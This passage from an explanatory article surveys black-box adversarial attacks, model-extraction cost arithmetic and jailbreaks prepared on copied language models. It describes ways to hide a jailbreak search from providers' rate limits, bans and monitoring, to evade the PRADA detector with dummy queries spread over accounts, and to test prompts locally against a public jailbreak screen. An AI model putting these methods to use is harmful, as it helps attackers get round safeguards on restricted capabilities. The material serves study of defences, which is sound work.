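If the target returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate its gradient from them. For a small step *h* in a direction *u*, the slope of the score *s* is approximately:

[ *s*(*x* + *hu*) − *s*(*x* − *hu*) ] / 2*h*

The earliest attacks that queried the target directly measured the slope for one pixel value at a time. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a complete gradient would take 536,406 queries, two for each value. Later methods change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the measured slopes into a rough estimate of the gradient.

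*Random search* doesn't use a gradient. The attacker tries a random change, keeps it if the score for the correct class falls, and otherwise tries the opposite change or a new one. One method of this kind, Square Attack, is among the most efficient known.

A target that returns only labels gives no sign of progress until the label changes. Attackers therefore start with an image that the target already puts in a different class from the original. They move it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, then follow the boundary to a point closer to the original. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first such attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. In the paper's own tests on ImageNet photographs, later methods needed a median of 328 to 9,731 queries, depending on the method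 and the measure of alteration.

Those figures are for attacks that accept any wrong class. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues, reports that when the attacker had to make the model output a chosen class, the best method using only the predicted label succeeded about 20% of the time after 10,000 queries. Methods that used every class's score almost always succeeded with the same number of queries.

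Many services fall between these extremes and return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use the top score alone, and it clearly beat the previous best method for that setting. But an attack that used only the label mostly did better still, so the extra information in a score helps an attacker only if there is a method that uses it well.

### Letting a surrogate propose the changes

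Hybrid attacks use a surrogate's gradients to choose changes to try and the target's outputs to decide which to keep. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) alternated between running an ordinary transfer attack on a public surrogate model and testing changes to the image on the target. For each test, they chose a small patch, favouring places where the surrogate's gradient was large, and queried the target with the patch made brighter or darker. They kept any change that moved the target towards an error.

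A second version also trained the surrogate during the attack. Each pair of queries shows how much the target's score changed for a known change in the image, so the researchers adjusted the surrogate until its gradient predicted that change. They also trained it to return the same scores as the target. This makes the public model a partial copy by the definition used here. The training does not need the service to return gradients, because differences between its answers contain some of the same information.

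The table gives their results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the target Inception-V3, which returned its scores. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong classification, and it could use at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | None | 88.2% | 1,726 |
| Simple random search | None | 97.8% | 875 |
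| Square Attack | None | 99.4% | 352 |
| Transfer only | Public model | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| Hybrid | Public model | 99.2% | 296 |
| Hybrid | Public model trained on the target's answers | 99.4% | 244 |

The second, fifth and sixth rows are the most useful to compare because they build on the same random search. Adding a public model saved 579 queries per success. Copying the target by training that model on its answers saved another 52, about 8% of the total saving. The saving from copying ranged from 9 queries on a ResNet-50 target to 73 on Inception-V4. It also depended on the public model used. With VGG-16, training raised the success rate slightly but did not reduce the average number of queries.

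These figures probably overstate how useful the public model is, since it was trained on ImageNet like the targets. It might be a less accurate guide to a company's private model, leaving the attacker more to correct using the target's answers. The averages also exclude failed attacks, but counting each failure as 10,000 queries would give roughly 1,075, 373 and 302 for the three comparable rows and would not change their order.

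Training the surrogate on earlier attacks also helped with new images. Yang, Jiang and colleagues kept the surrogate they had trained while attacking the first 1,000 photographs and used it, without further training, to attack another 1,000. Against Inception-V3, the attack needed 151 queries per success with this surrogate, compared with 183 with the original public model. An attacker who works this way uses no queries on the copy before attacking, because every query used for training is also part of an attack.

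### Comparisons that change when the assumptions match

Square Attack came close to the hybrids in that table without using a surrogate, and on VGG-16 it needed slightly fewer queries than either. It could presumably do better with a surrogate. Suya and colleagues tested this on another published comparison, in which ODS-RGF, using four surrogate models, had beaten Square Attack, which used none.

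They gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They prepared adversarial examples on the surrogates, sent those examples to the target, and then ran Square Attack only on the images whose examples had not fooled the target.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
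| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

The published ranking mostly reflected which method had access to surrogate models, and it reversed once both did. None of the four surrogates was a copy of the target. An experimenter who compared a copy with plain Square Attack on this target could have reported a twentyfold reduction in queries and credited it to copying, although ready-made models achieve the same reduction. To prevent such mistakes, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target during the search, how detailed the target's answers are, and how much relevant data the attacker starts with. They also note whether the attacker has pre-trained models.

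Transfer attacks can also rank differently when they are compared by local computing time. Researchers usually compare them after the same number of steps on the surrogate, but a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. In one test, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM over 100 steps, but it was almost twice as fast and did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images. Suya and colleagues report that the rankings of direct attacks can also change when they are compared by local running time instead of queries.

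Running an attack for longer usually made it more successful against the target. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogate was fooled would have missed much of the later gain. Against one hardened target, however, success peaked after about ten steps, and nothing the attacker could measure locally showed when to stop. A weak result from an attack prepared on a surrogate may therefore mean only that the experimenter stopped the local search at the wrong time.

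Suya and colleagues suggest that better copies could make hybrid attacks stronger, but they did not test this. They argue that copying for this purpose is easier than matching the target's predictions everywhere, since the copy only has to share the target's weaknesses. They also warn that copying can take many queries. One method that generates its own query images used at least 4 million on CIFAR-10 targets.

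### When a copy pays for itself

A copy has a large fixed cost and a small cost per attack, while direct search has no fixed cost and a large cost per attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a copy takes 6,000 queries. Attacks prepared on it succeed 60% of the time and use one query each, so a success costs 1/0.6, or about 1.67 queries. Direct search costs 300 queries per success. For *n* successes, copying is cheaper when:

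6,000 + 1.67*n* < 300*n*

The two sides are equal at about 20.1, so copying takes fewer queries in total from the 21st success. If making the copy takes *F* queries, attacks prepared on it succeed at a rate of *p*, and attacking the target directly takes *d* queries per success, then the two methods use the same number of queries after *F* / (*d* − 1/*p*) successes. The number of queries needed to make the copy matters most. If everything else stayed the same, a copy made with 800 queries, as some of the digit classifiers in earlier sections required, would save queries overall by the third success, while one that took 4 million would need about 13,400 successes.

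A copy saves far fewer queries per success if the attacker also has an independent surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's attacks succeed 40% of the time, again at one query each. That is 2.5 queries per success, only 0.83 more than with the copy, so the copy needs more than 7,200 successes to save the 6,000 queries used to make it. In an extreme real case, the Azure experiment by Zhou and colleagues, making the copy took 20 million queries. With the many-step attack that accepted any wrong class, the copy would need about 40 million successes to save that many.

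This assumes that the attacker can use any image that succeeds, and so can discard a failure and try another. An attacker who needs particular images to succeed could use direct search on the ones that fail, as Suya and colleagues did. That would take 300 queries per image if the failed images are no harder than the rest.

| Strategy | Queries in advance | Average queries per image | Total for 50 images | Total for 200 images |
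|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search only | 0 | 300 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Independent surrogate, then direct search | 0 | 181 | 9,050 | 36,200 |
| Copy, then direct search | 6,000 | 121 | 12,050 | 30,200 |

The copy now beats direct search from the 34th image onward and the independent surrogate from the 101st. Copying is therefore most useful to an attacker who has many specific inputs to get past the target, provided the target stays the same long enough. If the target's operator replaced the model after 50 images, the attacker in this example would have done better with the independent surrogate.

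### Total queries and flagged queries

So far, every query has cost the same. That is reasonable for a paid service that recognises flowers, but not for a filter that looks for abuse. If a social network's filter blocks an uploaded picture, the network may suspend the account, whereas an ordinary holiday photograph has no such consequence. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query *flagged* if the target puts it in a forbidden class, and write the attacker's cost as:

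cost = *Q*(total) · *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) · *c*(flagged)

*Q* is a number of queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query, and *c*(flagged) is the much larger additional cost of a flagged one. For six existing label-only attacks on ImageNet, with the image's original class treated as forbidden, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The proportion is high because these attacks repeatedly test points on both sides of the boundary. The theoretical search by Nelson and colleagues also produces many flagged queries. In the spam example, it takes 200 flagged messages to rule out a single cost level, and the researchers deliberately ignored whether anyone would notice.

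Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker finds the boundary. Imagine a line from an allowed image to the forbidden original, divided into 10,000 steps:

- A binary search halves the interval each time. It needs about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged.
- A search that moves one step at a time from the allowed end stops at its first flagged query, but may need 10,000 queries to get there.
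- A search in 100 large steps, followed by 100 small ones within the right interval, needs at most about 200 queries, and two are flagged.

Making more queries in total to have fewer flagged was worthwhile for one attack, RayS. The modified version needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. Modifying another attack, HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and increased unflagged queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. That trade would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

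In a test with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of sexual images, the modified RayS attack needed 79 flagged queries to reach a typical alteration of 32/255 per pixel value, while the original needed 172. An alteration of that size is visible, but it did not change what the pictures showed.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. They consider a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries would use up ten accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit. The second figure assumes that the attacker opens a new account instead of waiting a day, so a patient attacker would need far fewer. Their method uses the relative weight of flagged and unflagged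 queries to set how cautiously the attack approaches the boundary. It reduced the weighted query total or the size of the alterations by up to 40% in some settings.

Direct search is still conspicuous. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind evasion research, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Counting only flagged queries also changes the break-even point for copying. Suppose 10% of the 6,000 queries used to make the copy are flagged, along with half of the 300 queries in each direct search. Copying then starts with 600 flagged queries and adds about 0.67 per success, from attempts that fail, while direct search adds 150 per success. Copying produces fewer flagged queries in total from the fifth success. The queries that teach a copy the most about a filter are often the most likely to be flagged, because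 they are close to the boundary. If the attacker chooses such inputs and half of the copying queries are flagged, copying produces fewer flagged queries only from the 21st success.

### Who sees the search

The number of flagged queries matters only if someone can see them and connect them to one attacker. Where the attacker runs the search determines what the target's operator can see.

| Where the attacker searches | What the operator can see before the final attempt |
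|---|---|
| On a public model or independent surrogate | Nothing |
| On a copy | The queries used to train it, but not the search |
| On the target | The whole search, including many versions of the same input |
| On a surrogate, then on the target for failures | A shorter search, for only some of the inputs |
| On a product or model running on the attacker's own device | Nothing, if the device sends no reports |

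A direct search leaves a recognisable trace because successive queries are small variations on one forbidden input. The queries used to build a copy can be unrelated to the later attack, and the attacker can send them weeks earlier from a different account. An operator who watches for repeated variations may therefore catch a direct searcher but miss a copier, even though the copier sends more queries.

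The last row also covers models that run in a protected part of the attacker's own hardware, which Suya and colleagues give as the clearest case of unlimited queries. The attacker can't read the weights but can test any number of inputs. Copying then does little to help the attacker avoid detection, though it can still save time if the protected model is slow.

The search and the final attack may also involve different companies. The company behind the commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested expects customers to send it sexual images, so it charges the same for every query and has no reason to treat a flagged one as misconduct. If a social network used that detector, an attacker could search on the detector's own API and upload only the finished picture. The network would see one unflagged upload, and the detector company would have the incriminating queries but not know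 where the picture was going.

### The same comparison for language models

The jailbreak studies described earlier do not measure success, query count and visibility together for all three approaches, but some of their figures allow a partial comparison. Suffixes from a public model worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 without any preliminary queries. The imitation by Mu and colleagues did better in a different test, but only after 20,000 queries.

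The 20,000 queries average 400 for each of the 50 requests in that test, before the first attempt. Any direct method that needed fewer than that per request would have used fewer queries in total. It might also have been easier to notice, since refining prompts directly on the target produced about nine times as many flagged queries as the best attack through the imitation. Over thousands of requests, imitation could need fewer total queries, because one imitation can be used for all of them.

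That depends on the imitation producing jailbreaks that work. Against GPT-4o mini, on the more realistic set of 60 requests, the attacker gained about one extra success for 20,000 queries.

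## Resistance to copying as part of a misuse safeguard

Companies usually try to prevent copying to protect their revenue. There is also a safety argument for it. A safeguard that stops most attempts at misuse can still fail against someone who keeps trying, so providers of AI models also make trying slow and risky:

- **Rate limits** cap how many prompts an account can send in a given time.
- **Account bans** force an attacker whose prompts the provider has flagged to start again under a new identity.
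- **Patches** block a jailbreak soon after the provider sees it.

All of these measures work only if the attacker searches for an attack where the provider can see it. An attacker with a useful copy can search on their own machine instead, so resistance to copying protects these measures as well as the provider's revenue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans an account after ten flagged prompts, and that an attacker needs 500 flagged prompts to find a working jailbreak on the service. The search uses up 50 accounts. An attacker with a copy of the model can make the failed attempts in private. If half of the jailbreaks that work on the copy also work on the service, the attacker needs two attempts on the service on average. The attacker can also stockpile jailbreaks and switch to a new one whenever the provider patches the previous one.

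The argument depends on enough attacks transferring from the copy to the target. If only 1% transferred, the attacker would need about 100 attempts and ten accounts, and at 0.2% the copy would save nothing. The copy also has to work better than a public model, which hides the attacker's search just as well and requires no queries to the target. Evidence that it does is mixed. Imitating the target helped jailbreaks transfer between open-weight models and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it barely helped against GPT-4o mini on realistic requests.

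An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on a copy of the model hides that search from the provider, but still has to send the finished jailbreak to the service. If the harmful task takes many steps, the provider can monitor all of them.

### Models released with restricted abilities

In September 2026, two companies released models whose most dangerous abilities are meant for only some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is generally available and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programs, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone who got past Fable 5.1's additional safeguards would therefore be using the same underlying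 model as approved customers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find and exploit new vulnerabilities even in many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

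eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of the model refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and that only a group of testers initially has access for such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days of its first release. Many people can therefore collect its answers.

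A copy can help someone jailbreak such a model without being able to find security flaws itself. It only has to respond to jailbreaks in roughly the same way as the target, because the target finds the flaws once it is jailbroken. So even if a leading model's abilities are expensive to reproduce, its safeguards may not be hard to copy. Protecting the model's weights, one of the measures OpenAI announced in August 2026 while it was still assessing Astra, doesn't guarantee that they are, because the attacker trains the copy on the model's answers. It is uncertain whether such a copy would help against Astra or Fable 5.1, since the newest commercial targets in the imitation studies described earlier date from 2024.

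### Hiding scores and disguising refusals

A countermeasure may make a copy less useful for an attack even if it hardly affects the copy's accuracy. Juuti and colleagues compared copies trained on a target's full probabilities with copies trained only on its labels. Hiding the probabilities lowered a copy's agreement with the target by at most 3 percentage points, but had a larger effect on the success of attacks. The table gives the success rates of attacks prepared on copies trained with 50 images per class.

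| Target and attack | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, any wrong class | 65% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits, chosen class | 20% | 16% |
| Traffic signs, chosen class | 35% | 25% |

Hiding probabilities reduced these success rates by a fifth to a third. It made little difference when any wrong class of traffic sign counted as a success, and those attacks worked more than 90% of the time with or without the probabilities hidden. Chatbots that return only text already hide most of this information.

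A provider can also make the filter's blocks look the same as the model's refusals, so that an attacker can't tell them apart and train a copy of the filter alone.

Even with uniform refusals, response times could reveal which part of the system refused. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a filter that read only the prompt rejected jailbreaks in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. A filter that also read the model's answer had to wait for that answer, and took up to 8.8 seconds with one model and over 334 seconds with another. To hide the difference, a provider would have to delay the quick refusals. Uniform refusals would also keep users with harmless requests from learning why they were refused. An experimenter could measure the benefit of uniform refusals by copying the same system once with distinct refusals and once with uniform ones, then comparing how often attacks prepared on each copy succeed.

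### Detecting extraction queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues designed, looks for unusual patterns in a client's queries. For each new image, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that received the same label. With ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction methods often create images by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so certain distances occur far more often than in ordinary use. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates how closely they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit falls below a threshold.

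The researchers report that PRADA can detect all earlier extraction attacks without false alarms, but its results on their own attacks are less reassuring. The table gives results for a traffic-sign classifier, with the threshold set so that no simulated ordinary user triggered an alarm. The success rates are for attacks aimed at a chosen class and prepared on copies trained with about 111,000 queries.

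| How the attacker made new images | Attack success with the finished copy | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Papernot and colleagues | 41.1% | 430 |
| Random colour shifts | 27.5% | 550 |
| Steps towards randomly chosen classes | 84.8% | Not detected |

PRADA failed to detect the method that produced by far the most dangerous copy. A stricter threshold detected it after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms when a simulated user sent successive photographs of one sign taken at decreasing distances, as a self-driving car would.

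When detection works, it can prevent most targeted attacks. PRADA usually detected the attack soon after the attacker began sending artificial images, when the copy had learned from little more than the initial photographs. If the provider cut off access at that point, the success rate of the best targeted attack would be about 17% instead of 84.8%. Detection would come too late to stop attacks that accept any wrong class, because these usually succeeded with only five photographs per class.

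An attacker who knows how PRADA works can hide the extraction among dummy queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 to 10 additional queries for each useful one. For example, copying a digit classifier with 1,600 queries would require another 14,274. They calculated these figures from the distances needed, without producing the queries. Several simple ways of producing them failed, so the real number may be higher. But PRADA examines each client separately, so under its rules an attacker could spread the 1,600 queries over 16 accounts without triggering the test, unless the provider linked the accounts.

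### Changing the target

Regularly replacing a filter should make copies of it outdated, but ordinary updates may change too little to do this. As described earlier, after seven months of updates to antivirus products, attacks guided by older copies were only about 7 percentage points less successful. An update helps only if it changes how the target responds to the attacks. A filter retrained on mostly the same data may keep many of its weaknesses.

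A provider could instead choose randomly among several filters for each prompt. An attacker can counter this by sending a prompt several times and recording the most common answer, as Moshruba and Parsa did with randomly varying image classifiers. Switching filters on a schedule makes this method less useful and leaves the attacker less time to gain enough from a copy to justify making it.

Defenders can also make the target unlike the models available to attackers. Juuti and colleagues copied digit classifiers with one to five layers, using either the target's architecture or one of the four others. Using a different architecture lowered the success of non-targeted attacks in 19 of 20 cases, by up to 85% of the original rate, though two of the reductions were smaller than 1%. Keeping an unusual architecture secret may therefore help. The evidence for language models is less clear. Suffixes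 from public base models failed on versions defended with Snare, but Snare's built-in traps may explain this better than the difference between the models.

### A comparison across extraction methods

A provider doesn't know which extraction method an attacker will use. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on language models, keeping the models and the number of queries the same wherever the methods allowed. They used open-weight models as targets and returned only text to the attacker.

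Three of the defences were query detectors, including a version of PRADA adapted to text. The researchers tested them on two extraction methods with 1,000 queries each. One method used a fixed collection of prompts, 80% of which came from real chatbot conversations. The other started with three prompts and generated the rest from templates and follow-up questions. The table gives the share of 50-query batches that each detector flagged.

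| Detector | Fixed collection | Generated prompts | Harmless batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

There were only four harmless batches, so 25% is a single false alarm. The difference between the two extraction methods is much clearer, since MMD and SEAT detected every batch of generated prompts but almost none from the fixed collection. The studies that improved jailbreaks through imitation also used ready-made collections of mostly harmless instructions, so detectors like these might miss the copying that matters most for misuse.

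Three other defences alter the target's answers to make them less useful for training. Their effects also depended on the extraction method. One of them, ADS, lowered the accuracy of copies trained on generated prompts from 63.3% to 59.8% and made their answers much less similar to the target's, but it slightly raised the accuracy of copies that learned to prefer the target's answers to their own. Another, DOGe, made copies trained on generated prompts slightly more accurate and more similar to the target.

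The remaining four defences are meant to prove that a suspect model is a copy, either by hiding a signal in the target's answers or by comparing the two models' behaviour. They worked inconsistently across extraction methods. Even a reliable version would do little against an attacker who prepares jailbreaks in private, because the provider cannot examine the copy. They are more useful against a competitor who sells a copy.

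One of these tests also suggests that a public model can resemble the target more than a copy does. The researchers measured how often other models gave the same answers as the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 508 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller public model from the same family | 70.5% |
| Copy trained on generated prompts | 46.7% |
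| Qwen2.5-7B, from which all the copies started | 27.8% |
| Two copies trained on the fixed collection | 25.2% and 25.4% |

An attacker could have downloaded the model that best matched the target without sending any queries. Two of the copies agreed with the target slightly less often than the model they started from did. Agreement on multiple-choice questions may not predict whether jailbreaks transfer, but these results suggest that a company that publishes smaller versions of its model may gain little from making the larger one hard to copy.

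Collecting more answers did not reliably improve the copies either. In tests with Llama models, a simple copy trained on 100 answers was 60.7% accurate and one trained on 10,000 was 60.5%, but the second copy's answers were less than half as similar to the target's. Much of the copies' ability probably came from the public model they started as. Limiting the total number of queries would have done little to reduce these copies' accuracy.

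Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, similarity and detection, but did not prepare attacks on the copies. They found that defences that work against one extraction method often fail against another. Their results cannot show which defence best protects a safeguard, because a small change in accuracy can accompany a larger change in attack success, as with hidden probabilities. Preparing the same jailbreaks on copies made with and without each defence would answer that question.

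### Should a safeguard rely on secrecy?

According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Juuti and colleagues applied it by assuming that the attacker knew PRADA's algorithm and exact threshold. By the same standard, a filter is not secure enough if it becomes ineffective once someone copies it.

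Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Someone reported a collision in Apple's NeuralHash within hours of the reconstruction's publication. Anyone can examine a public filter such as Llama Guard, and its developer can use the weaknesses they report to improve the next version.

However, the comparison with cryptography is imperfect. An encryption key is short, separate from the rest of the system and easy to replace, but a neural filter has no equivalent part. Its weights determine all its decisions, and anyone who has them can use gradients to search for mistakes. Juuti and colleagues wrote that no existing defence stopped all adversarial examples, and they called keeping a model confidential a "partial mitigation". Even so, withholding a filter can considerably reduce the success of attacks. As described earlier, access to Llama Guard 3 made attacks on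 a system that used it far more successful.

Secrecy can delay an attacker without being the main defence. A provider could publish how it built and tested its filter, give selected outsiders full access, and withhold the weights from everyone else. An attacker would then need time and queries to copy the filter, and the provider might detect the attempt or change the filter in the meantime.

A provider could mistake this delay for robustness. To avoid that, it could have testers attack the filter twice, once with the filter's weights and once using only a copy. The first result would show how well the filter would resist attack if its weights leaked, and the difference between the two would show how much protection secrecy adds. If attackers with the weights almost always succeed, the provider needs other safeguards that will still work once someone makes a good copy.

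### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

Defenders can also exploit the transfer of jailbreaks between models. In May 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed a system that screens each prompt by having a small model draft answers and a public filter, Llama Guard 2, check them. The small model only needs to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the model being protected. Its answers can be poor because users never see them.

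Compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, the system reduced missed attacks by 32.4% on average, but the reduction varied widely by type of jailbreak. It was 57% for suffixes found with gradients and 7.7% for prompts that a program develops by gradually modifying jailbreaks written by people. The suffixes had also transferred better from large models to small ones, so the system worked best on the attacks that transferred most. But when Mu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o mini through an imitation of it, the modified prompts were the ones that worked. The system may therefore be least effective against the kind of attack that benefits most from copying.

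The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, as did the filter alone, though an appendix gives 95% at a slightly more lenient threshold. Rejecting a jailbreak took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, much less time than the main model takes to give a full answer. Cai and colleagues tested the system only on older open-weight models, the newest from 2024.

Cai and colleagues did not test the screen against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could search for a prompt that makes the main model answer harmfully while the small model's answer stays harmless. They argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different units, which complicates a search using both models' gradients. But the attacker doesn't need the small model's gradients. In their tests, both the small models and Llama Guard 2 were public, so an attacker could run the whole screen locally and discard every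 prompt it would block. Using a private small model would make this harder, though the attacker might then try to copy the screen as well.

A copy could also help the attacker because it can inherit errors from the main model that independent models are less likely to share, as the experiments on conferrable examples showed. A jailbreak that exploits such an error might work on the copy but not on the small model, so the screen would miss it. Cai and colleagues did not test jailbreaks prepared on copies.

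### Official statements and evidence of real attacks

Research on copying language models often emphasises harms other than misuse. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* names threats to intellectual property and user privacy, although it also cites a study in which the copy had similar weaknesses to the original. Liu and colleagues describe a risk to a model's confidentiality and economic value. Yao and colleagues address misuse more explicitly, naming easier jailbreaks as a motive for copying a guardrail.

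In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Claude Fable 5 would redirect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was treating distillation as a high-risk use, but this doesn't establish that it was concerned about attacks prepared on copies. It might equally have wanted to stop competitors from copying Claude, or to prevent others from building a model with Claude's dangerous skills and none of its safeguards.

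The NIST and MITRE catalogues name the technique, but MITRE rates it "demonstrated" rather than "realized", which suggests that its evidence comes from research rather than criminal use. The Proofpoint case is the closest to a real attack among those described earlier, but security researchers carried it out and made their findings public.

A criminal attack of this kind would be hard to confirm, because the provider has no record of the attacker's search for a jailbreak on the copied model, which connects the copying to the jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on the first attempt could be a warning sign, but it would look the same to the provider if the attacker had prepared it on a public model or found it online.
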